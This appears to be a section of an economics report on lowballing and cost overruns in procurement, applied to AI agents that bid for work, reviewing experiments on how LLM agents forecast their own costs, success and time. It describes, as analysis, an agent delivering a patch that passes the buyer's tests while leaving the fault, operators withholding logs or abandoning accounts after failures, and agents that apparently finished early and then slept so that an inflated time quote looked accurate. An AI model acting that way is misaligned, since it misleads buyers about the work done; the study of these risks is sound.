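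Pledging something of value against an estimate is an old idea. Makovšek and Bridge (2020), in *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, quote the Roman engineer Vitruvius, who wanted to revive a Greek practice in which a master builder pledged his property until the work was done. The treasury covered an overrun of up to a quarter of the estimate, and the builder paid anything beyond that out of his property.

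Payment in advance has the opposite effect to a deposit. In Birulin and Izmalkov's *On Cost Overruns in Procurement* (2013), paying a larger share up front lowers both the bids and the winner's incentive to finish. The buyer does best to pay everything on completion if contractors have unlimited funds. When their funds are limited, some could not afford to finish on those terms, so the best advance is more than zero but less than half of the price.

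### Cutting quality or losing money early

Suppose a proper repair costs 100, while a patch that passes the buyer's tests but leaves the underlying fault costs 65. An agent that quotes 70 and delivers the patch makes a profit of 5. No overrun appears, because the agent spent less than it quoted, and the buyer pays later when the fault returns. This works only if the buyer can't tell the patch from a proper repair at delivery. Makovšek and Bridge note that a fixed price strengthens the temptation to cut quality. They don't consider this a problem on roads, where design standards are well established and supervision is effective, but none of the studies they reviewed explicitly controlled for quality. Spagnolo (2020), in *Cost Overrun and Procurement Competence in Sweden*, thinks poor quality, which public buyers seldom measure, may matter even more than overruns.

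An agent may also accept a loss on its first jobs to earn good ratings. Under AI-Work's standard score, an agent whose reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.8 can double its price and still get about the same score. A loss of 30 on an early job pays off if the better rating brings in an extra 4 on each of ten later jobs, but not if the operator retires the agent after five of them. Unlike hold-up or default, this plan gives the agent a reason to do the first job well and absorb the loss itself, so the first buyer gets good work below cost.

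### Whether the buyer loses

A low bid need not hurt the buyer, even when the agent plans to raise its price later. If A could extract only 12 later instead of 30, A would break even at a quote of 88 and B at 85. B would then win with a quote just under 88 and collect another 5 later. The buyer would pay about 93, compared with nearly 100 if later increases were impossible, because A's expected gains let it bid lower and force B to give up some of its profit.

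Herweg and Schwarz (2017), in *Optimal Cost Overruns*, argue that a foresighted buyer may do best to invite an overrun. Suppose two agents could make a minimal repair for 50 and 55, or a full repair for 80 and 100, and the buyer values the full repair at 60 more than the minimal one. A second-price auction for the full repair would cost the buyer 100. The buyer could instead auction the minimal repair and then negotiate an upgrade with the winner, splitting the gains equally. The upgrade would cost the first agent 30, so it expects to gain 15 from the negotiation and bids 35, which is 15 below its cost for the minimal repair. The upgrade would cost the second agent 45, so it expects to gain 7.5 and bids 47.5. The first agent wins and receives 47.5 for the minimal repair, then 45 for the upgrade. The buyer pays 92.5 in total, which is almost twice the initial price but less than the 100 it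 would have paid by auctioning the full repair.

The saving arises because the agents' costs are closer together for the simple job, which makes competition tighter. In this model the agent with the lowest costs also gains most from the upgrade, so it always wins. A and B also differ in bargaining power, which is why the wrong agent can win in their case. The argument also requires a buyer who anticipates the low bids and plans the tender around them. Herweg and Schwarz cite evidence that contractors foresee later changes when they bid, but acknowledge that no direct evidence shows buyers exploiting this. Spagnolo's review of public procurement suggests that many buyers do not. Spagnolo considers most documented overruns harmful, especially those that follow an unreasonably low bid from a supplier expecting to renegotiate. The review usually links these overruns to buyers who failed to protect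 themselves in their scoring rules and contracts.

### Evidence from public works

A Czech reform in October 2016 allows an unusually direct test. Until then, a public buyer facing a cost overrun generally had to hold a new competition. The reform let buyers adjust the existing contract instead, within limits. It also covered contracts awarded up to three years earlier, whose bidders had not expected that option. De Jaegher and colleagues compared construction, where overruns are common, with industries where they are rarer.

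On construction contracts, the reform lowered the average winning bid by about 3.1% of the contract's estimated value. The final price did not change on contracts awarded after the reform, but it rose on older contracts, where firms had bid without knowing that they could renegotiate. About 40% of construction contracts awarded a year after the reform were renegotiated, and across the sample renegotiation raised the price by 7.9% on average. Multiplying the two figures gives about 3.2%, close to the fall in bids. Competition therefore seems to have lowered bids by roughly as much as renegotiation later added to the price.

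This result supports the claim that firms bid lower when they can renegotiate, and counts against the claim that buyers pay more on average. Some of the fall is probably harmless, with firms no longer padding their bids against overruns. The wrong firms may also sometimes win, since those that had renegotiated more often before the reform tended to win more contracts after it. But De Jaegher and colleagues found no significant fall in the productivity of winners. They also show that the average price can stay the same even if some contracts go to firms with higher costs.

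The other studies that Makovšek and Bridge review have mixed results. In India, politically connected firms bid lower on power contracts and did not index their prices to energy costs, which made a later renegotiation more likely. Connected firms in the United States also bid low at first and were three times as likely to renegotiate successfully. When Italy introduced first-price auctions for public works, bids fell but delays grew. The Californian paving contracts are the main counterexample. Makovšek and Bridge explain that bidders there could foresee where changes would be needed, and that competition removed the profit from those changes. Lowballing seems to do the most damage when some bidders have an advantage over their rivals in renegotiation.

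Makovšek and Bridge also report that the evidence on infrastructure does not match theory well, but the failed predictions concern how to buy, not whether firms lowball. In theory, negotiating with bidders and combining design with construction should reduce renegotiation, but the evidence does not clearly show that they do. Contracts that demand high certainty about cost are also disproportionately expensive on large projects, even without renegotiation, because bidders charge heavily for risks they can't assess. A buyer who uses such contracts to eliminate overruns may therefore pay more from the start.

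Their review also cautions against treating overruns as proof of lowballing. On conventional road contracts, the final cost averages at most about 9% above the winning bid. The most common direct cause is the client expanding the job, followed by design errors and omissions.

### Which routes are open to AI agents

Defaulting looks like the easiest way for an agent's operator to profit from bidding below cost. If a marketplace lets operators open new accounts cheaply, an operator can easily leave a bad record behind, and forfeits nothing if the old account has no balance. In the default example, such an operator would bid 60 for a job with an expected cost of 100. Escrow, which OKX's marketplace uses for complex work, stops the operator from keeping the buyer's money after walking away, but it doesn't penalize walking away. Cheap new accounts also weaken the case for taking an early loss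 to build a record, because wary buyers will give less weight to a short one.

Under metered billing, the buyer pays for any overrun, so an operator that gives a low forecast doesn't need to renegotiate and risks only a complaint or a lost customer.

Under a fixed price, the scope for hold-up depends on how much it costs to bring in another agent. In the earlier example, an agent has read 275,000 tokens over ten rounds. A replacement starting from nothing might have to read about as many to reach the same point. If the buyer can hand over the record, the replacement can instead read all of it once, which takes 50,000 tokens. The replacement may even run on the same model, so the buyer can get a much closer substitute than a second builder would be, and within minutes. The first agent can therefore extract little on a small repair, but it could extract more on a project lasting months, particularly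 if it made design decisions that it never wrote down.

Complete logs would also make it harder to bill for work that never happened or to skip checks unnoticed. But this only helps if the buyer has the logs, and an operator that plans to raise its price has a reason to withhold them. Bans on abnormally low bids and penalties to reputation could block some of the other ways to profit from bidding below cost, if the buyer can tell such a bid from an efficient agent's low price.

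### A hold-up experiment with language models

In an October 2026 experiment, Yao, Ye and colleagues tested whether language models exploit a partner's sunk costs (*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*). Models played a seller and a buyer. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine to the buyer's site, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the machine, so once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing and the seller is still better off accepting. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the machine, and both sides lose a possible gain.

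The main study ran 1,440 games between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, or between two copies of Sol, under five sets of terms. Each agent had instructions to maximize its firm's profit. The table shows how often the seller adapted the machine. The figures for people come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, which used different subjects and procedures, so the comparison is rough.

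| Terms | Theory predicts adaptation | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | no | 41.5% | 0% |
| Non-binding reference price of $15,000 | no | not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | no | 23.4% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000, otherwise no sale | yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer its own price | no | 67.2% | 0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the buyer can renegotiate. Allowing renegotiation lowered adaptation somewhat among people and eliminated it among the models. The sellers explained that the buyer would ignore the $15,000 option and offer them close to zero, and that they would accept.

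They had good reason to expect this. When Yao and colleagues asked new buyer agents what they would pay for an adapted machine, none offered more than $1,000. Opus buyers that continued their own earlier conversation sometimes offered more. Without a contract, 11 of 64 offered at least the $8,000 that adaptation had cost. All 768 sellers that received a low offer for an adapted machine accepted it.

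The pattern hardly changed when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize profit, described the rules in plain language without payoff formulas, or dropped the statement that the deal was a one-off. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved much the same when paired with Sol. Across all these variants, only 2 of 5,194 sellers adapted when, in theory, they should not have.

The models did not avoid investment simply because a contract was weak. When there was no contract and the seller could name the price, every seller adapted. In another test, the buyer could not renegotiate, but Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that adapting would lower the seller's profit, and 184 of 185 sellers declined to adapt.

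In this game the buyer exploits the seller, which is the reverse of lowballing. But the models did two things that lowballing through renegotiation requires. They predicted how a later bargain would go before committing themselves, and they took nearly everything from a partner with no alternative. They also showed the foresight that Herweg and Schwarz expect of buyers. Under the fixed price, every buyer agent refused to sign because it would have paid $15,000 for a machine worth $10,000 to it.

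Each agent in the experiment knew the full rules and exact payoffs and had only a few moves to consider, while an agent bidding on a real job, such as a software repair, would have to guess how much it could extract later. The games were also one-shot, with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and no free conversation, so agents could not build reputations or bargain at length. The safe contract worked because the rules of the game made renegotiation impossible, and Yao and colleagues did not test whether two firms could bind their agents in the same way.

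Above all, the experiment had no bidding stage. A test for lowballing would need several agents to state their expected costs privately and then compete for a job, with the winner allowed to reopen the price in some games but not in others. Bids that fell further below stated costs when the winner could reopen the price would be evidence of lowballing.

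## How well AI agents foresee their own costs and failures

An agent can deliberately underquote a job only if it can roughly estimate the cost, and often it can't. When researchers asked agents to forecast their own work, with no rival bidding and no reward for a low figure, most predicted too few tokens and too high a chance of success. Newer models' forecasts of time, however, were more often too long.

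### Grading a forecast

Suppose an agent has ten bugs to repair. It will fix four of the five easy ones and one of the five hard ones. The table compares three agents that have this same ability but forecast it differently.

| Agent | Forecast for each easy bug | Forecast for each hard bug | Average forecast | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
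| Accurate | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 75% | 85% | 0.80 | 0.32 |

An agent is well calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, an agent with perfect calibration fixes four in five of the bugs it rates at 80%. An agent that rates every bug at 50% and fixes half of them is also perfectly calibrated. An agent that forecasts an 85% chance of success on average but succeeds only half the time is overconfident.

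Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The flat agent's forecasts are right on average but don't distinguish easy bugs from hard ones.

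The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. For an 80% forecast, the squared gap is 0.04 if the repair works and 0.64 if it fails. The overconfident agent gets the worst score of the three, but its operator, unlike the flat agent's, could improve the forecasts by using past records to read "95%" as 80% and "75%" as 20%.

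An agent that is poor at telling easy jobs from hard ones can underquote for that reason alone. Suppose two agents compete to fix bugs, each attempt costs $8, and the buyer pays only on success. Attempts succeed 80% of the time on easy bugs and 20% of the time on hard ones. An agent that estimates these rates accurately breaks even at $10 on an easy bug and $40 on a hard one. A rival that expects a 50% success rate on both quotes $16 for each. The rival loses the easy jobs and wins the hard ones, on which it spends $8 per attempt and collects $3.20 on average.

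### Why token estimates come out low

Because an agent rereads its whole record in every round, n rounds that each add a tokens require it to read

a × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 40 rounds of 2,000 tokens each, that comes to 1.64 million, although the text itself is only 80,000 tokens long. An agent that goes by the length of the text will be too low by a factor of about twenty. If it knows the formula but expects 30 rounds instead of 40, it will forecast 930,000 tokens, so an error of 25% in the rounds becomes one of 43% in the tokens.

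Even a correct average number of rounds gives too low an estimate of token use. If a job is equally likely to take 20 rounds and use 420,000 tokens or take 60 rounds and use 3.66 million, it will take 40 rounds and use 2.04 million tokens on average. An estimate based on a single 40-round job would be lower than that.

Costs like these have a long upper tail, because a job can run over its typical cost by much more than it can run under. A simple model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average cost is then the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which is 1.65 times the median if σ is 1. In that case, an agent that quotes a median of $6 will quote too little on half its jobs, and the jobs will cost $9.89 on average. The single most likely cost is lower still, at $2.21. A quote of $9.89 would exceed the actual cost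 on 69% of jobs but only break even overall.

Random variation between runs would produce a σ far below 1. Bai and colleagues typically found that the most expensive run on a bug cost twice as much as the least expensive run on the same bug. If costs are lognormal, that gap implies a σ of about a third, which puts the average only 6% above the median. A wider spread would have to come mostly from what the agent doesn't know about the job, and the agent could reduce that uncertainty by examining the job more closely before it quotes.

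### Forecasts for 500 software bugs

Bai and colleagues also asked each of their eight models to forecast its own token use on the 500 bugs. While forecasting, the agent could open files and run the existing tests but could not write a fix. Each model forecast its input and output tokens separately, three times per bug.

The highest correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation between bugs. For input tokens, the highest was 0.38, for Kimi K2. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than most models on both kinds of token. Forecasts this imprecise could help a buyer identify jobs that may be expensive, but they are a poor basis for a fixed price.

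All eight models underestimated their token use on most bugs, and they underestimated input tokens the most. Their forecasts stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached millions of tokens, as one would expect if the agents overlooked the effect of rereading.

The instructions included a worked example that put one repair at about 1.27 million tokens. The models might have stayed close to that figure, so Bai and colleagues repeated the test without the example. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions reliably. Both did worse without it, underestimating by more than before, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

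Forecasting also costs money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 32% as much on a forecast as on the task itself, and GPT-5.2 spent less than 6%. Two older Claude models spent more than twice the cost of the task, yet their forecasts were not the most accurate. If five agents each spent 32% of a job's cost on estimating it, the estimates would cost 1.6 times as much as the job, and the four agents that didn't get the job would have to recover what they spent from other work. Agents with many competitors therefore have a reason to spend less on estimates.

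### When a low list price costs more

Choosing a model with a lower price per token does not always reduce an operator's costs. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to run, by a factor of up to 28. In the paper's May 2026 revision, which covered twelve tasks, the share rose to 32%.

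A model with a lower price per token can cost more per answer if it uses enough extra tokens. An answer that takes 50,000 tokens at $2 per million costs $0.10, while one that takes 10,000 tokens at $5 per million costs $0.05. Most of the tokens can be reasoning that the model generates before its answer. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost in runs that used it, and the share rose when the user asked for more effort.

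The cheaper model may still have been a good choice despite these reversals. As *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out, Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analyzed cost separately from quality, so a more expensive run may have produced a better answer. But an operator that multiplies a new model's list price by the old model's token count can quote far below cost.

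### Forecasts made partway through a job

An agent has more information once it has started work. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps it estimate what it still needs, using five models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, fixing software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse. Lin and colleagues recorded a full run and then showed the same model the record up to each step. The model had to give a range for the tokens or other resources it still needed, or declare the task impossible.

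In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges were too low more often than too high. On software bugs that the models went on to fix, the range contained the true figure 6.5% to 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. Success at the tasks correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates (about 0.35), so a buyer can't assume that the agent that does the best work also gives the best estimate.

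The models also forecast failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping each run at the first forecast of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Contracts worth one dollar

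Forecasts of success affect a quote when the operator bears the cost of failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write short Python programs. A model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences, each offering a model nine contracts in a row with its earlier decisions and results still in view. Half the tasks were ones that all the models in the original test could solve, and half were ones that none of them could. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

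Every model overstated its chances of success on the first contract and still did so on the ninth. By then the models had failed about half of the contracts they took on, and their instructions had warned them that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

The models' decisions changed more than their forecasts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated chances of success only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose. It could already tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones to some extent, and being more selective let it use that ability, which had not improved.

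Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the decisions made sense given the stated probabilities. A model that cares only about average profit should accept any contract with a better than even chance. The models were stricter than that, but they were consistent, and a cutoff that depended only on a model's profit so far accounted for nearly all of its decisions. Suppose the cutoff is 70% for a model that has earned nothing yet. At the cutoff, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

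0.7 × value of gaining $1 = 0.3 × harm of losing $1,

and a lost dollar weighs 2.33 times as much as a gained one. All the models were averse to risk in this way. They made approximately rational decisions from probabilities that were too high.

When an overconfident but risk-averse agent prices a job, the margin it adds for risk offsets some of the error in its forecast. But the agent bases that margin on possible losses, so the margin won't necessarily be largest on the jobs where the agent is most overconfident.

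Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in the contract experiment, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before stating its chances. They therefore ran a further test that included reasoning models, using about 500 software bugs that each took many steps. The reasoning models were no better at forecasting than the others. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In another test, on 1,140 single-step tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

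### Before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a separate agent as the forecaster, running on the same model as the agent doing the work. The working agent was given 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files. The forecaster could read the code but not run it before the work began, saw the record so far during the work, and saw the finished repair afterward. The table gives the average forecast at each stage.

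| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter done | Half done | Three-quarters done | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

An agent would base its quote on the forecast it makes before starting work. If an attempt costs $8 and the buyer pays only on success, an agent relying on GPT-5.2-Codex's average forecast would quote $11.43 but need $22.86 to break even. With Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast, it would quote $8.08 but need $36.36.

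The Brier scores for these early forecasts were 0.33 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster that ignored the task and always gave the model's overall success rate would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. An operator doesn't know that rate in advance but could estimate it from a few dozen similar jobs well enough to beat its own agent's forecasts.

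The models' confidence fell as the work went on, but by nearly the same amount on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the decline was of little use for predicting which tasks would fail. Claude Opus 4.5 became too pessimistic, forecasting 17% success when 27% of its repairs would work. Once the forecaster saw a finished repair, its confidence jumped back up. For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair raises the forecaster's confidence and draws its attention away from how hard the task was.

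Kaddour and colleagues got better results with a different instruction, which told the forecaster to look for bugs in the finished repair before giving a figure. The average forecasts fell to 61%, 62% and 47%, at about twice the cost of an ordinary review. With GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the forecasts fell equally for good and bad repairs, so an operator could get the same effect more cheaply by subtracting a fixed amount from each forecast.

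These tasks were difficult for the models of the time, and a model that often fails has more room to overstate its chances of success. A model that succeeds on 95% of its jobs can overstate them by at most five percentage points. Overconfidence should therefore shrink on these tasks as models improve, but it may persist on harder work that buyers start to delegate.

### Forecasts of time

Time is the main exception to this optimism. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, from trivial programs to difficult ones. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The models often estimated minutes for work that took seconds.

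Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have learned from text how long tasks take people, but can't observe their own speed, which depends on the hardware that runs them. Models may also judge a task's length by how hard it sounds. In 11 pairs of tasks where the harder-sounding one was quicker, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task only twice. Two small open models tended to underestimate instead, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their estimates had no significant correlation with how long the tasks took.

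In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested much newer models as working agents. Each model forecast how long it would need for 222 tasks, then carried them out in separate runs with no time limit.

| Model | Forecasts that were too long | Average ratio of forecast to actual time | Median forecast | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
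| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |

The models can't have made these errors only by copying human schedules, because they expected to work faster than humans. In a preliminary study, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as the model itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long. Sol still underestimated its own speed. A buyer who compared median forecasts would see no difference between Sol and Fable 5.1, although Sol's median task took less than half as long as Fable 5.1's.

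Sol's forecasts rose nearly in proportion to actual time, so an operator could remove most of the bias by dividing them by three. Individual forecasts would still be inaccurate, since even Fable 5.1, which had little average bias, was typically wrong by a factor of 2.6. The averages also give every task equal weight, but an operator that pays for computing by the hour cares about total time. A few very long jobs with low forecasts could outweigh many short ones with high forecasts.

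A buyer can't always check a time estimate by timing the work, because some agents can control how long they take. When told to work for a set period, Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable 5.1. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept. An agent that had quoted too much time could do the same, and the buyer would then record the estimate as accurate.

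### Which way the errors run

These forecasts were biased even though the agents were not competing for work. No experiment rewarded a low cost estimate or an inflated chance of success, and in the contract experiment overconfidence cost the models money. The errors therefore came from poor estimation rather than deliberate underquoting.

Whether an agent overestimates or underestimates can depend on the unit. It could forecast 15 minutes and 400,000 tokens for a repair, then finish in six minutes after using 1.6 million tokens. A generous time estimate would therefore not imply a generous price estimate. The difference may arise because people have written a great deal about how many hours work takes but very little about how many tokens an agent will reread.

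The direction of the error also depends on the model, and the evidence on tokens and success covers only models released by the spring of 2026. Newer models may forecast these better, but *AgentTime*, which tested newer models, measured time instead. An operator that wants to correct its quotes therefore needs records from its own agent, in the unit the contract charges for. A correction based on time forecasts would lower a token quote that was already too low.

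## When the most confident bidder gets the work

If a buyer pays only for successful work, an agent that overstates its chance of success will quote too low a price, which helps it win the job. In the MarketBench auctions, Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each model's bid from its own forecasts, so their results show how forecast errors lead a model to win or lose jobs.

### How confidence lowers a bid

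The formula gives the payment at which an agent expects to break even:

bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

Here p is the agent's stated chance of success, and the penalty for a failed repair is $2. If an attempt costs $0.10 in tokens, an agent with p = 0.9 bids $0.33 and an agent with p = 0.6 bids $1.50. Against a secret reserve drawn uniformly between $0 and $1, the first agent wins two auctions in three and the second wins none. An agent with p below two-thirds can't win even if its tokens are free.

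Token forecasts affect bids in this auction much less than stated chances of success do. If the first agent expected to spend $0.02 instead of $0.10, its bid would fall by 9 cents. Raising its stated chance of success from 80% to 90% lowers the bid by 29 cents, because the penalty is much larger than the token cost. Without a penalty, an agent that forecast only a fifth of the tokens it would use would bid a fifth of the right price.

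### Six models and 93 bugs

Each model read the bug report and the test commands, then estimated its chance of fixing the bug in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. The results came from separate runs in which the models could run tests and revise their work. In the table, a positive skill score means the forecasts were more accurate than always predicting the average pass rate.

| Model | Pass rate | Average stated chance | Tokens used | Tokens forecast | Skill |
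|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6% | 92.9% | 56,000 | 1,800 | −0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 35,800 | 14,800 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 53,100 | 18,300 | +0.018 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | 4,000 | 2,600 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 25,000 | 2,900 | −0.195 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | 28,300 | 2,600 | −0.305 |

The models were about equally good at the work but differed widely in confidence. Gemini overstated its chances of success by 12 percentage points, while the three GPT models understated theirs by 13 to 17. All six models forecast too few tokens, and the median forecast was 19% of actual use. That figure comes from the paper's appendix table. The main text gives 2%, which Fradkin and Krishnan's essay *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* attributes to Gemini alone.

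The GPT models' underconfidence may partly reflect how Fradkin and Krishnan asked for forecasts. Their request did not describe the tools the model would have, and a model can't forecast its success well without knowing them, because success depends on the whole agent. On 50 of the bugs, GPT-5.2 fixed 74% with the full set of tools but only 48% in a simpler setup, even with two attempts at each bug. A forecast of 63% would be too low for the full set of tools and too high for the simpler setup.

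The next table shows the results when the same forecasts were used as bids. The last column shows what the model would have earned if it had known which bugs it could fix and declined the rest.

| Model | Auctions won | Reported profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
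| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |

Gemini's confidence explains nearly all of its success. Its stated 92.9% chance of fixing a bug implies a bid of $0.15 plus a little for tokens, and a $0.15 bid wins 85% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed as many bugs, but its average forecast implies a bid of at least $0.61. GPT-5.2-pro had the same skill score as Gemini but won only 5.3% of its auctions, though its higher computing costs also raised its bids. So whether a model overestimated or underestimated its chances mattered more than how far off its estimate was.

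Each auction had one bidder facing a random reserve, so these figures are not shares of a contested market. Gemini took no work from another bidder, and there was no winner's curse from having the lowest of several estimates. Each model still won mainly the bugs it was most confident about, which is a milder form of selection. In a direct contest with bids based on average forecasts, Gemini would have underbid Opus for jobs that both do equally well.

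### Whether overconfidence paid

Gemini also had the largest reported profit, but whether this shows that overconfidence is profitable depends on how profit is defined. Fradkin and Krishnan define realized profit only as the bid evaluated against whether the repair passed, which doesn't specify whether a failure cost the model $2.

A rough check suggests that it did not. If Gemini bid $0.15 every time, it would win 85% of auctions at an average reserve of $0.58, and 80.6% of its repairs would pass. If each pass earns the reserve minus the bid and each failure earns nothing, the result is $0.29 per task, close to the reported $0.303. Charging $2 for each failure and leaving out computing costs gives about $0.06.

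Even that $0.06 would disappear if computing cost more than about $0.08 per job won, which is about $1.40 per million tokens at 56,000 tokens a job.

The simpler measure is correct on average for a model with accurate forecasts, because its bid already includes the right allowance for failure. An overconfident model's bid includes too small an allowance, and the measure leaves out the rest of its expected failure cost. By this measure, bidding zero would always do best. If failures did cost $2, Gemini would have earned about $0.11 per task before computing costs by always stating its true pass rate, nearly twice what it earned by overstating it. MarketBench therefore shows that overconfidence wins work, but doesn't show that it is profitable.

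Overconfidence could still be profitable if the operator escapes the penalty. An operator that collects payment for successes and abandons its account after failures would earn close to the reported profits.

### Showing each model its own record

Fradkin and Krishnan then tried to correct the forecasts by giving each model a short card with its record on the other bugs. The card listed the model's pass rate, its average stated chance of success and how far it usually underestimated its token use. For one bug, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that it had fixed 81.5% of the others after forecasting 76.6%, and had used 2.4 times as many tokens as forecast. If at least five of the other bugs came from the same software project, the card also gave the model's record on those.

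The average stated chance rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the pass rate of 79.0%. The average Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169, though the forecasts remained slightly worse than a constant forecast equal to the pass rate. The median token forecast rose only to 25% of actual use, even though the models had seen on the card how far off they usually were.

The card shifted wins from Gemini toward the OpenAI models, but average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. In their essay, Fradkin and Krishnan argue that the card informed models of their general ability but gave them too little information about each bug. A buyer choosing between agents needs those that forecast a 90% chance of success to succeed more often than those that forecast 60%. But the profit figures are weak evidence that the card failed. If the measure leaves out the cost of failures, it would fall when Gemini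 raised its bids to a sensible level.

### A live trial with noisy results

In the simulated auctions, the bids did not affect who did the work. Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a trial on 50 of the bugs in which they did. Six models each submitted an asking price and a chance of success, and the operator picked the highest score:

p × (value − asking price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected computing cost.

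A repair was worth 90 credits. Without the last two terms, an agent that states a 90% chance of success and asks for 30 credits scores 54, the same as an agent that states 60% and works for free. The score did not discourage overconfidence, even though the penalty for failure grew with the stated chance. Above a stated chance of 25%, a higher claim always reduced the expected penalty in the formula because it made failure look less likely.

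If a repair failed, a different model could try. All the rows below use the same 50 bugs and the same simple tools, with up to two attempts per bug.

| Method of choosing | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Bidding, first run | 29 |
| Bidding, rerun | 23 |
| Bidding, with each model's record | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |

The central router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which assigned the work after reading descriptions of the tasks and the available models, cost hints, and summaries of the models' reputations. It beat the rerun of the market by four bugs. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the market's poor rerun mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, got more of the work and did it badly.

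Fradkin and Krishnan also warn against reading much into these comparisons. The two bidding runs had nominally identical conditions but differed by six bugs, more than the gap between the router and either run. The same caution applies to the apparent gain from showing models their records. They think the first market run beat GPT-5.2 mainly because it could try different models, but its lead was not statistically significant either.

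Better tools made a larger difference. GPT-5.2 fixed 35 of the bugs when it ran through OpenAI's Codex with twice the time limit, but it used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million for the first market run. Because more spending can raise the success rate, Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should eventually quote success rates at different budgets, instead of a single price that doesn't show how hard the agent has chosen to try.

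### Correcting an agent's stated confidence

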